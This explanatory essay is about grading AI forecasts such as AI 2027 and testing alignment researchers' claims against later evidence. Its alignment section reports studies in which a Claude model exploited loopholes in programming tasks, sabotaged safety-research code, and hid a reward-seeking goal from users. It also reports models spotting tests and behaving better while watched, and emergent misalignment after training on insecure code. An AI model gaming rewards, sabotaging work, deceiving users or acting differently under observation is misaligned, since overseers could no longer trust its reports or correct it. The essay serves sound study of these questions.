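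The grading is also complicated by a change in the authors' view of the starting point. The scenario's central quantity is how much AI speeds up research on AI software, which it predicted would reach 1.9 times by the end of 2026. The authors later decided that AI had been less useful in early 2025 than they had thought. A controlled trial had found that programmers worked more slowly with it. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as their original estimate for the start of the story, and they put progress on this measure at only 17% of the predicted pace.

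Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose forecasters think AI speeds up research by 20% today and predict 50% for next year. A year later they estimate 25%, but they also conclude that the original figure should have been 5%. Measured from 20%, the speedup has grown by 5 of the predicted 30 points, which is 17% of the expected pace. If they measure from 5% instead, it has grown by 20 points, or 67% of that pace. One critic treated the 17% as the most important number in the grading, since the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. Kokotajlo replied that the speedup was growing about as fast as expected but from a lower level. Both have a point, because research was behind schedule but was moving faster than a sixth of the expected speed.

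The worst score in August was for public concern. The authors had chosen a survey question to measure it, and the survey showed no increase. They wondered if they had picked a bad measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader objected that people who work on AI would have that impression anyway, because they mostly meet others who care about it. Kokotajlo conceded that outsiders should trust the survey over the authors' impressions. A different objection is that public concern doesn't belong in this average, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people worry about it. Leaving it out would have raised the multiplier.

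A multiplier also can't represent a predicted event that may never happen, because it only measures pace. In the scenario's account of mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes a huge effort to obtain computing power. Lifland and colleagues think they would have heard if this had happened, and count the section as "more of a miss". The method includes a check for whether reality is "veering off in a different direction entirely", but no score for the result.

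Finally, the authors did not decide until August whether their dates described the real future or one in which nobody deliberately slows AI down. Their supplementary material implied that they allowed for slowdowns, but some of them had assumed there would be none. They now forecast what will happen if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. This is clearer, but it makes the new dates hard to compare with the old ones. It also lets them attribute a missed date to a slowdown, which they are campaigning for. They are entitled to that defence because they announced the condition in advance, but a grader will have to decide how much of any delay a slowdown caused.

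### Outside graders

An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), concluded that reality was "roughly one month behind the scenario". A delay of one month after about five months implies about 80% of the scenario's pace. The check also concluded that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September, but no model had scored the predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified even by December.

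Another outsider has followed 53 of the scenario's predictions for about a year, with AI agents gathering evidence and a person approving each verdict.

| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

In the tracker, 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) are confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding those that are emerging or can't be tested yet, the figure is 27 of 31 (87%). The tracker's maintainer sees a pattern of dangers arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. The main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself about a year before an AI in the story does so. The maintainer also writes that most capability predictions are running behind, but only four of the 53 have that verdict, so either the list has few capability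 predictions or some of the late ones are under "emerging". The maintainer checks verdicts against the AI 2027 authors' own grading, so the tracker's rough agreement with them isn't independent confirmation.

An outsider's scorecard for a different work, *Situational Awareness*, uses verdicts more carefully. *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued it was strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Two years later, the grader sorted eight of its predictions into three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one was that freely available models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret methods. By mid-2026, the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind.

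A reader objected that open models were still well behind and that investors plainly believed the leading companies had an advantage. The grader accepted that "open models will fade" and "secrecy gives no lasting advantage" are separate claims, and someone could think the first was wrong and the second undecided. The scorecard's best feature is stating what would change each verdict. This verdict would go back to "open" if open models fell more than about eighteen months behind for two generations in a row. Unlike a multiplier, the scorecard can also show that events went in another direction. But eight labels without probabilities can't show whether Aschenbrenner was well calibrated, and "on track" can cover anything from slightly late to far ahead.

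### Modes, medians and newspapers

The pace multiplier compares reality with a story that its authors already considered somewhat fast. A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were later. The mode can come before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. For example, a forecaster might give artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later decades. The mode is then 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance passes 50%.

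When the authors began writing, 2027 was also Kokotajlo's median. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median had moved to 2028 by publication, and they kept the old date partly because it "would be annoying to change".

In late 2025 and early 2026, several newspapers reported that the AI 2027 team had postponed its predictions. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complain in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal year, 2027, with new figures based on medians. The same papers mistook the default forecast on the project's website for Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's later estimates. Comparing 2027 with Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030 suggests a delay of almost four years, but the old and new medians are about two and a half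 years apart. The authors admit that they hadn't made their old medians or their new mode easy to find.

The table shows how the medians moved. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

| Date of forecast | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Automated coder, Lifland |
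|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

If Kokotajlo expected in April 2025 that the scenario's mid-2027 events would happen in mid-2028, he expected AI to progress at about 70% of the scenario's pace, which is close to the grades of 65% and 75%. Lifland's median for a slightly stronger version of the automated coder was 2030, compared with early 2027 in the scenario, which implies a pace of only about 37%. So a grade of 65% meant that AI was behind the published scenario, about where Kokotajlo expected and well ahead of where Lifland did. This comparison leaves out any slowdown Lifland expected later in the decade, but it shows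 why forecasters should compare the grade with their own medians before changing their forecast dates.

### Learning or noise

None of these milestones has arrived yet, but the forecasters have been revising their dates. The best evidence that they are learning is that they say what prompted the revisions. In July 2025, Lifland moved his AGI median two years later, after corrections to the team's model and the trial in which programmers slowed down. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why they then moved their forecasts earlier. New measurements had convinced them that time horizons were doubling every four or four and a half months, rather than the five and a half they had assumed. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At his new doubling time,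 that change alone brings his forecast for that coder forward by about six months.

Other forecasters reacted in similar ways. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also moved towards later dates. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a move towards expecting faster progress, because the writer had underestimated AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check. The writer had expected it to be about four times longer than on METR's tasks, but it was about twenty times longer. These shifts suggest that the evidence changed, although the forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo announced his move to the end of 2029 the day after a conversation with Greenblatt.

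The reason to think the revisions were noise is that the forecast dates moved later and then earlier again. A forecaster who uses evidence well can still reverse direction like this, because evidence can mislead for a while. The revisions are also small compared with the forecasters' stated uncertainty. In August, Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for the automated coder were January 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070. But almost any news over a few months would fit ranges that wide, so it is hard to say that a forecast was wrong.

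Events in November 2026 tested the model much more sharply. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given that result less than a 4% chance.

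Events in November should have matched the scenario's June 2026 according to the August estimate of 75%, but they matched its April 2027 according to the new estimate of AI's effect on research. The new estimate covers AI progress as a whole, not just software, so it isn't quite the measure that scored 17% in February. It is still close enough to show that one average is a poor guide to the scenario's separate parts. METR also said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate wouldn't surprise it, and a figure near the bottom of that range would remove most of the conflict between the two estimates.

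The surprise also undermines some of what the authors thought they had learned. In August, they had estimated the date of the automated coder from time horizons, from revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers. The estimates were similar, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But all three methods fed into the same model, and the authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. Lifland's lesson was that he had been right in 2025 to choose a later date than the model's because of its unknown flaws. In August he again chose a later date than the model's, but by a smaller margin. By November he and the other authors all expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone than the automated coder, to arrive in 2027. If the November forecasts are right, both lessons made the August forecasts worse.

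Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 a little under 50%. He suspects that many people were making changes they should have made months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the acceleration. The April update offers some support for this. In it, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that AI company researchers they respected expected automated research sooner than they did, but chose to give those views little weight. Todd scored a range of forecasters in October and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while almost everyone else had expected slower progress than occurred.

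In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are now changing their minds too quickly. Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier post, but argues that they apply only to AI research. Many people with later forecasts already accept that AI may automate that research soon. They doubt that it will then quickly master everything else, because other kinds of work need data that takes time to collect. METR's report has no evidence on that point, so it shouldn't change their minds. *AI 2027* gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If nobody deliberately slows AI down, that forecast can be scored at the end of 2027.

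## Testing claims about how AI systems would behave

A pace multiplier measures how fast events are following *AI 2027*, but not whether real AI systems would turn on people, as the AIs do in one of the scenario's endings. Long before the scenario was published, alignment researchers predicted that AI systems would exploit mistakes in the goals people gave them, behave better during testing than afterwards, and spend very little time near human level before going far beyond it.

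Claims about how AI systems would behave rarely include dates. They usually apply only to systems above some level of capability that nobody specified, so when one hasn't come true, its supporters can reasonably answer that today's systems aren't capable enough.

### When rival theories expect the same thing

Two theories can also make almost the same predictions until late in AI development. Suppose Ana thinks that training AI on human feedback makes it safe, and Ben thinks it only makes AI look safe until it is powerful enough to resist correction. Both expect the chatbots of 2026 to be mostly helpful. If they both gave this a 90% chance, then by Bayes' rule, seeing mostly helpful chatbots doesn't change the odds between their theories.

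Ben would do worse if his theory allowed anything to happen early on. Suppose chatbots could have turned out helpful, stupidly literal, hostile or erratic. Ben gives each possibility 25%, while Ana gives 70% to helpful and 10% to each of the others. When the chatbots turn out helpful, the odds shift in Ana's favour by a factor of 2.8 (0.70 divided by 0.25), and an observer who had considered the two theories equally likely should put 74% on hers. If the chatbots had turned out erratic, the odds would have shifted in Ben's favour by a factor of 2.5.

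People in the alignment community have argued about which of these cases they are in. In one forum debate, a pessimist expected AI "to look pretty great until it explodes". An opponent replied that a theory compatible with anything before the explosion should lose credibility relative to theories that predict the present. Someone else compared this to judging a theory of Go by a move in chess. On that view, a theory about AI far beyond human ability needn't imply anything about chatbots, so how chatbots behave can't be evidence against it.

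The Go defence works if the pessimist adopts an ordinary forecast for the early period, such as that companies will mostly sell chatbots that do what customers want. Ben then gives helpful chatbots the same 90% as Ana and loses nothing. But he has to make this forecast before he sees the chatbots, and his theory of advanced AI can't depend on a premise that also applies to chatbots. The opponent thought pessimists often relied on such a premise. If it is very hard to get a machine to do what people mean, it should have been hard to get a chatbot to do it.

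It also helps to ask when problems should start. An optimist in the debate asked when training on human feedback would stop working, and one pessimist answered that it would probably fail for opaque systems that act very independently and know a lot about their own situation. The pessimist didn't expect these systems to fail by following instructions too literally. This answer is still vague, but it gives researchers something to look for as AI agents become more independent.

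### Whether human values were supposed to be hard to specify

The most detailed argument over an old claim of this kind began in October 2023, when Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). It concerned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked. MIRI had written for years about the problem of specifying human values, which means giving a machine an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is. Barnett argued that:

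1. MIRI's writers had described this problem as hard.
2. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant, not what they literally asked.
3. Developers would therefore soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good, and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's.
4. This part of alignment was therefore easier than MIRI had thought, and its researchers should become somewhat more optimistic.

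Barnett did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand human values, or that GPT-4 cared about them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He thinks it is fairly straightforward to get something into an AI's predictions but very hard to get it into its preferences. Human values are complicated, so there is more to get into the preferences and more that can go wrong. He compared GPT-4's understanding to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be a real part of the machine but don't bring it much closer. Barnett objected, fairly, that Yudkowsky was refuting a claim that the post explicitly rejects in its opening lines.

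The old texts support each of them on a different point. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome happens. You use it to get your mother as far as possible from the centre of a burning building, and it blows up the building and throws her body into the air. The essay concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In 2024, Yudkowsky added a note saying that the example doesn't involve an AI. The device has no mind and can't take instructions in English, so the story can't show that AI would misunderstand people. It shows someone failing to write down what they want, which is the problem Barnett had in mind.

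In its 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, MIRI warned that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals must still be built to pursue them. Yudkowsky made the same point in the argument six years later. But MIRI also wrote in the agenda that writing out people's full intentions for a machine was "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks", and proposed that AI learn them from data instead. In 2016, Soares had written that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey told it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. He described two critical jobs, learning the right values and making sure that the system acted on them.

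Popular accounts were less careful. *Value is complex and fragile* (2012), an introduction for general readers, warned that a mind that hadn't evolved with us "wouldn't know what not to do". Someone who learned about the subject this way could easily have concluded that AI would lack common sense.

MIRI said all along that making AI care about human values was a separate and serious difficulty, and it also said that specifying those values would be hard. GPT-4 is evidence against the second claim. How much it should raise anyone's overall optimism depends on how likely they think it is that AI can be made to care. Suppose a researcher in 2016 thought there was a 50% chance of solving specification in time and, if that succeeded, a 20% chance of making AI care, for a 10% chance of success overall. If GPT-4 raises the chance of solving specification to 90%, the overall chance rises to 18%.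 For a researcher who also started at 50% on specification but put the chance of making AI care at 2%, the same evidence raises the overall chance from 1% to 1.8%, which is little reason for more optimism.

Soares doubted that GPT-4 had done even that much, because a superintelligence would search for extreme ways to satisfy whatever function it had, and the function would have to remain reliable far outside the situations people normally judge. One of Barnett's critics compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a stranger with the same question, which is just as easy to program and doesn't solve alignment either. Someone else replied that a stranger would be slow and lack context, while a language model could be part of the system's own thinking. Another researcher argued that a better understanding of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones, so what matters is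 whether good goals have become easier to specify relative to bad ones.

This argument continues because the participants don't agree on what would show that an AI cares about something. One participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences, rather than sharing them, when it reliably acts on them. Barnett thought there was little strong evidence either way.

To try to settle part of the dispute, Barnett asked for examples of things people can do that models won't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares replied that if a model trained only on text from before 1990 were asked what superintelligent machines should do, he didn't expect it to suggest indirect answers, such as working out what people would want if they knew more. He considered this test only loosely related to the main question, so a model that passed it probably wouldn't have changed his mind much.

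### Exploiting flaws in objectives

MIRI warned in its 2017 agenda, as quoted by Barnett, that a superintelligence might meet its goals in "clever, unintended ways". Its example was a system that tries to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects.

AI systems far short of superintelligence now find unintended ways to score well. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, the alignment researcher Owain Evans describes an experiment at Anthropic. Researchers trained a Claude model in programming much as the company normally does, but included tasks with loopholes that let it score well without doing the work. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming. When the researchers had it help with real code for safety research, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work.

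The cheating fits the original warning well, but the sabotage fits less well because wrecking safety research wasn't a way to score higher on programming tasks. The agenda described a machine that pursues a flawed goal too faithfully, while Anthropic's model seems to have developed a generally bad character. Someone who had read only the agenda would have correctly expected loopholes to be a problem, but partly for the wrong reason.

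The experiment also raised a problem for optimists. In the forum debate about early evidence, one of them had argued that the signal used to reward a model doesn't have to be perfect "or even that good" to produce the desired behaviour. This seemed right for chatbots in 2023, but Anthropic's result shows that some flaws in the reward can do a lot of damage.

The researchers chose tasks with loopholes, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen by accident. Evans gives another example that was accidental. Anthropic had trained some internal models to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure how dangerous its models might be without safeguards. Researchers later found that these models had some malicious tendencies of their own.

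### Behaving well under observation

A commenter in a 2013 forum discussion warned about flawed designs that "appear to operate well while the AI is in subhuman mode". The commenter argued that correcting an AI's mistakes would give the AI a reason to hide them once it was nearly as clever as its developers.

If this is true, safety tests become less informative as AI gets better at recognising them. Suppose a safe system passes a test 95% of the time. A dangerous system that doesn't recognise the test might pass 40% of the time, so the safe system is 2.4 times as likely to pass. If the dangerous system usually recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, the safe system is only 1.06 times as likely to pass.

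There is now evidence of models hiding things. When users asked the cheating Claude model about its goals, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, but that people wouldn't like that. It then told the users its goal was to be a helpful and harmless assistant. Since 2025, AI companies have also reported models writing in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test.

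Evans doesn't think current models are very strategic, because they often write their plans where researchers can read them. The 2013 warning was about an AI clever enough not to do that, so these results are at most an early sign of what the warning described. Models are getting better at reasoning without writing anything down, although they still seem to have little control over which thoughts they write.

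*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes instead that models act misaligned because they are trying to please the people studying them. If so, a model should behave better when it doesn't suspect a test, whereas a model that hides bad intentions should behave worse. In 2025 Anthropic reported that suppressing one model's internal signs of suspecting a test made it misbehave more in some tests. That favours the explanation that models hide bad intentions, though the intervention might have worsened the model's behaviour for other reasons. Both explanations could also be right about different experiments.

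### Passing through the human range

In 2010 a forum writer suggested that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". The writer compared the difference in difficulty to the gap between George W. Bush and Albert Einstein, and Yudkowsky called the line well said. If the claim were true, AI would go from ordinary human ability to overwhelming power very quickly, and researchers would have little time to study systems near human level.

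AI systems have understood English sentences well since at least GPT-4's release in 2023, and at the end of 2026 they don't control the Earth. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues, quoted by Barnett, acknowledged that they hadn't expected AI to be so good with language before it could match people in general science, and that this changed some of their views. Yudkowsky also wrote that they hadn't expected GPT-4, and that AI's path is harder to predict than where it ends up.

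People disagree about whether the 2010 claim has failed. One reader went back to the original comment, where the commenter doubted that AI would take as long to get from English to controlling the Earth as computers took to get from legal chess to beating grandmasters, which was a few decades. On this reading, the claim could still come true in the 2030s. But the evidence already counts considerably against the view that the transition would take weeks or months. If someone holding that view gave a 30% chance to AI understanding English at least three years before it surpassed people at everything, and a gradualist gave it 90%, this outcome triples the odds in the gradualist's favor.

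The speed also varies by subject. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and sixteen months later Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. That is roughly the kind of jump the Bush and Einstein comparison suggests. Yet in August 2026 Cotra still judged that no AI could organise a wedding for a hundred guests. A forecaster who predicts a short passage through the human range needs to say which abilities count and how much time counts as short. AI research seems to have sped up in late 2026, so the rest of the passage could be much faster than the part we have seen.

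### Predicting experiments before seeing the results

Researchers can test some of their ideas about AI behaviour before superintelligence exists by predicting the results of experiments on current models. The best-known attempt concerns a 2025 paper by Evans and his colleagues, who trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples in which an assistant gives a user code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious advice or praised the Nazis, although nothing in its new training data was about either. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

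Before telling people about the result, the team ran a small survey to see if anyone could predict it. Evans reports that respondents didn't expect it, and he isn't aware of any earlier theoretical argument that predicted it. Surveying people beforehand gives better evidence of surprise than asking them afterwards, when hindsight bias would affect their answers. But Evans gives no probabilities, and respondents who thought the result had a 30% chance would have much less to learn from it than respondents who gave it 1%. The team also already knew that its result was striking, and if researchers only run surveys about striking results, they will underestimate how well their colleagues can predict results in general.

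The team's further experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class mostly didn't either. Evans suspects that training more easily turns a model into a generally bad assistant than into an ethical one that misbehaves only when writing code, because the second is such a strange character. This explanation is plausible, but he came up with it after seeing the result. One forum reader thought the main lesson should be that nobody had predicted this kind of misbehaviour, and that the next kind might be just as surprising.

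Researchers also disagree about what the results mean. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes training models on harmless but unusual preferences. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned, as did 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on a taste for toilet humour and similar subjects. Another team had found about 4% after training on deliberately bad code. *Position* interprets its results as showing that harmless data can make a model misaligned, but the scoring may instead be picking up answers that are merely odd. Scoring rules also differ between papers. *Position* counted an answer as coherent if an AI judge gave it more than 50 out of 100, while *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* excluded only answers below 30.

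Some teams record their own predictions. TurnTrout's *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* describes a project on a neural network trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and the team wanted to know where the network would go when the cheese was somewhere else. Each member wrote down predictions before the experiments, partly to notice when the results surprised them. Before publishing the results, the team invited readers to make predictions too. One reader predicted that the network would head for the top right unless it came close to the cheese, but acknowledged having already discussed the results with the team. It is hard to find people who know enough to make a good prediction but haven't already heard the results.

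Chen, Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) by having AI systems make the predictions. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would make a particular kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery, more common. They found the answers by training the models and testing them on multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option. The final test used datasets and models that the forecasting system hadn't seen, and the models were all more capable than those it had learned from.

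Leading AI models did badly when simply asked for a forecast. On a version of the test where misbehaviour increased in exactly half of the cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Anthropic's Fable 5 was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. A more structured system was right 69.7% of the time. In that system, an AI read the dataset and rated how strongly and how broadly it encouraged bad behaviour. A simple statistical model then combined these ratings with how common each kind of misbehaviour was in earlier experiments and how often the model being tested already showed it.

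On the original test, the structured system's Brier score was 0.134. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the cases, so someone who knew that figure and forecast 22% every time would score about 0.17. The system was clearly better, but not by a huge margin.

Its most useful component was the rating of how broadly a dataset encouraged bad behaviour. The researchers included it because earlier work on emergent misalignment had suggested that models pick up a generally bad character. An idea that researchers developed after one surprising result helped to predict new ones, which is some of the best evidence that the field can learn from failed expectations about behaviour. This evidence covers only one kind of training, though, and a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in a long conversation or when working as an agent.

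### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If people take a warning seriously, the danger may never appear, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. People still argue about whether this happened with the year-2000 computer bug, which did little damage after programmers spent years fixing it. Today's chatbots may be helpful partly for a similar reason, because developers trained them to follow people's intentions. An optimist can fairly reply that such training turned out to be much easier than many researchers had feared.

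Suppose a researcher warns that a new system has a 40% chance of causing a serious accident unless its developer adds safeguards, and a sceptic puts the chance at 2%. If the developer does nothing and no accident happens, the evidence favours the sceptic by 1.6 to 1 (0.98 divided by 0.60). Now suppose the developer adds safeguards that both agree would cut the risk to at most 5%. The researcher then expects no accident with at least 95% probability, and the sceptic with at least 98%. The absence of an accident would barely favour the sceptic and wouldn't support the researcher, who would be wrong to cite it as proof that the safeguards worked.

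To score a warning like this, the researcher should forecast what will happen both with and without the safeguards. Someone then has to find or create a case without them. That is too dangerous for many of the risks that concern alignment researchers, but it can be done in a laboratory. Chen and colleagues used their system's ratings to remove suspicious examples from a real training dataset, then compared the resulting models with models trained on the full dataset. Removing the examples usually reduced the share of misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, but made little difference in an audit based on open-ended conversations. Without the comparison, they could have credited the filter with good behaviour that would have happened anyway.

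Warnings about AI can also help bring about the behaviour they describe, because language models learn from text that includes them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that how this text describes AI can make models more or less aligned. However, even the models that initially behaved best in its experiments became misaligned after further training on data known to cause emergent misalignment, so what people write about AI is at most part of the explanation for misalignment. If a future model deceives its developers in just the way an old forum post described, anyone grading the post as a prediction will have to work out whether it helped cause the deception.

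## How much a few outcomes say about a forecaster

Suppose AI passes 30% of the tests in a long series. Maya gave it a 30% chance on every test, and Leo gave it 15%. Maya's forecasts are perfectly calibrated and Leo's are half what they should be, but telling the two forecasters apart by their scores takes surprisingly many tests.

Leo's Brier penalty is 0.2325 higher than Maya's when AI passes a test and 0.0675 lower when it fails. Maya is ahead by an average of 0.0225 per test, but the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.14. A grader who wants an 80% chance of detecting Maya's lead at the usual 5% significance level needs about 290 independent tests. Over ten tests, Leo would have the lower total penalty 38% of the time.

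Fewer questions are needed when people disagree more, so if Leo had said 2%, about 84 would be enough. Using Bayes' rule also takes fewer questions, if either Maya or Leo is exactly right. With Leo's actual forecast, each pass doubles the odds in Maya's favour and each failure cuts them by 18%, so the odds would typically reach about 20 to 1 after 42 tests. In real disputes, though, both people are usually somewhat wrong.

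These figures also assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI seldom are, since one better model can pass a dozen tests in the same month. If every pair of questions has a correlation of r, then n questions carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. The 2022 tournament, in which there was no clear difference in accuracy between the groups of participants, had 38 resolved questions. With a correlation of 0.2, those 38 questions would carry as much information as about 4.5 independent ones, and even a thousand would carry slightly less than five.

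The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. The tournament also covered subjects such as climate, so its average correlation may have been lower, and at 0.05 the 38 questions would count as about 13 independent ones. Its four questions about AI tests were probably more closely related than its questions were on average. A grader would learn less about the forecasters from a fifth AI test than from a question whose answer depends on something else.

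### Spectacular predictions

People notice whoever predicted something big that almost nobody else expected, and they rarely wait to see how that forecaster does on hundreds of questions. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that correctly predicting such an event can be a sign of poor judgment.

Suppose the stock market crashes in 5% of years. A careful analyst predicts a crash in 2% of years and is right half of the time. A reckless analyst predicts a crash in 40% of years, chosen at random. The careful analyst correctly predicts a crash in 1% of all years (2% × 50%), and the reckless analyst does so in 2% (40% × 5%). If the two types are equally common, two-thirds of the analysts who correctly predict a crash will be reckless, even though a careful analyst's prediction is ten times as likely to be right.

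This happens because people notice correct predictions and ignore wrong ones. The reckless analyst raises a false alarm in 38% of years and the careful one in 1%, so anyone with their full records could soon tell them apart.

Denrell and Fang support their argument with two laboratory experiments and with professional forecasts published in the Wall Street Journal. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the forecasts covered interest rates and inflation every quarter for three years. The experts who had a big success with a forecast that went against the consensus were the least accurate in the long run. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions, and so more likely to get an extreme one right.

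The comparison with AI is imperfect. Interest rates and inflation usually stay within a range that economists know well, but AI progress has no such range. If most people keep expecting too little of it, someone who keeps predicting more may understand it better. Someone who gives a surprising event a 16% chance is also claiming less than someone who predicts it outright, since they still expect it not to happen. But the finding is a good reason to look for the failed predictions of anyone who is famous for a correct one.

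### Yudkowsky's early predictions

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* lists six examples of Yudkowsky's misses. Garfinkel openly says he cherry-picked them, and he considers two fairly clear-cut. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team's AI to surpass people "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010".

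Three other examples concern arguments that Yudkowsky's supporters still accept, such as the case for a very abrupt takeoff. The last is that he has not publicly taken these mistakes into account.

Defenders replied that Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, that the 2001 text called its dates "only a guess", and that a critic could write a similar post about any leading figure in the movement. Other readers answered that disavowing a prediction doesn't remove it from someone's record. That is true, but a person who has understood a mistake is less likely to repeat it.

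Yudkowsky has written that his teenage self was plainly wrong about when advanced AI and nanotechnology would arrive, though he thinks it unfair to blame anyone in 1999 for not giving probabilities. He also admits that he lost money betting against the progress of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. But Garfinkel had wanted him to explain specifically what the failed nanotechnology forecast had taught him about predicting doom from AI.

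Two failures mean little unless we know how many predictions Yudkowsky made. If he had made twenty independent predictions, given each a 70% chance, and been perfectly calibrated, he would still have had a 99% chance of at least two failures.

Garfinkel at first planned to argue that some dramatic, overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but wasn't sure the examples were representative and dropped the claim. As Garfinkel understands it, fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, and it closely resembles Yudkowsky's present fear of AI. This argument would have been stronger than a cherry-picked list, because a career has only a few guiding beliefs and a critic has less freedom to choose among them. Even so, the two clear failures are weaker evidence than two independent outcomes would be, because they come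 from the same young man within about two years and both reflect a general expectation that technology was about to run out of control.

Some people also hold hits and misses to different standards. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* doesn't accept Yudkowsky's loosely worded successes as a track record. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues complained that its author had nonetheless promoted Garfinkel's list, which has no scores either. The author replied that if someone claims to anticipate events well, it is fair to point out their apparent mistakes. That is fair, but their apparent successes should then count too.

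### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how advanced AI would arrive. They gave few probabilities but disagreed on many points, and later events are relevant to most of them.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Favoured so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon will advanced AI arrive? | Sooner than most people think | Perhaps in centuries | Yudkowsky |
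| What will come first? | AI built from scratch | Digital copies of human brains | Yudkowsky |
| What sort of design will work? | A fairly simple, general one | Many specialised parts | Yudkowsky |
| How much will data and computing power matter? | Less than insight | A great deal | Hanson |
| Who will build it? | Perhaps a small team in a basement | Many contributors across the economy | Hanson |
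| How abrupt will the change be? | Extremely | Much more gradual | Unsettled |

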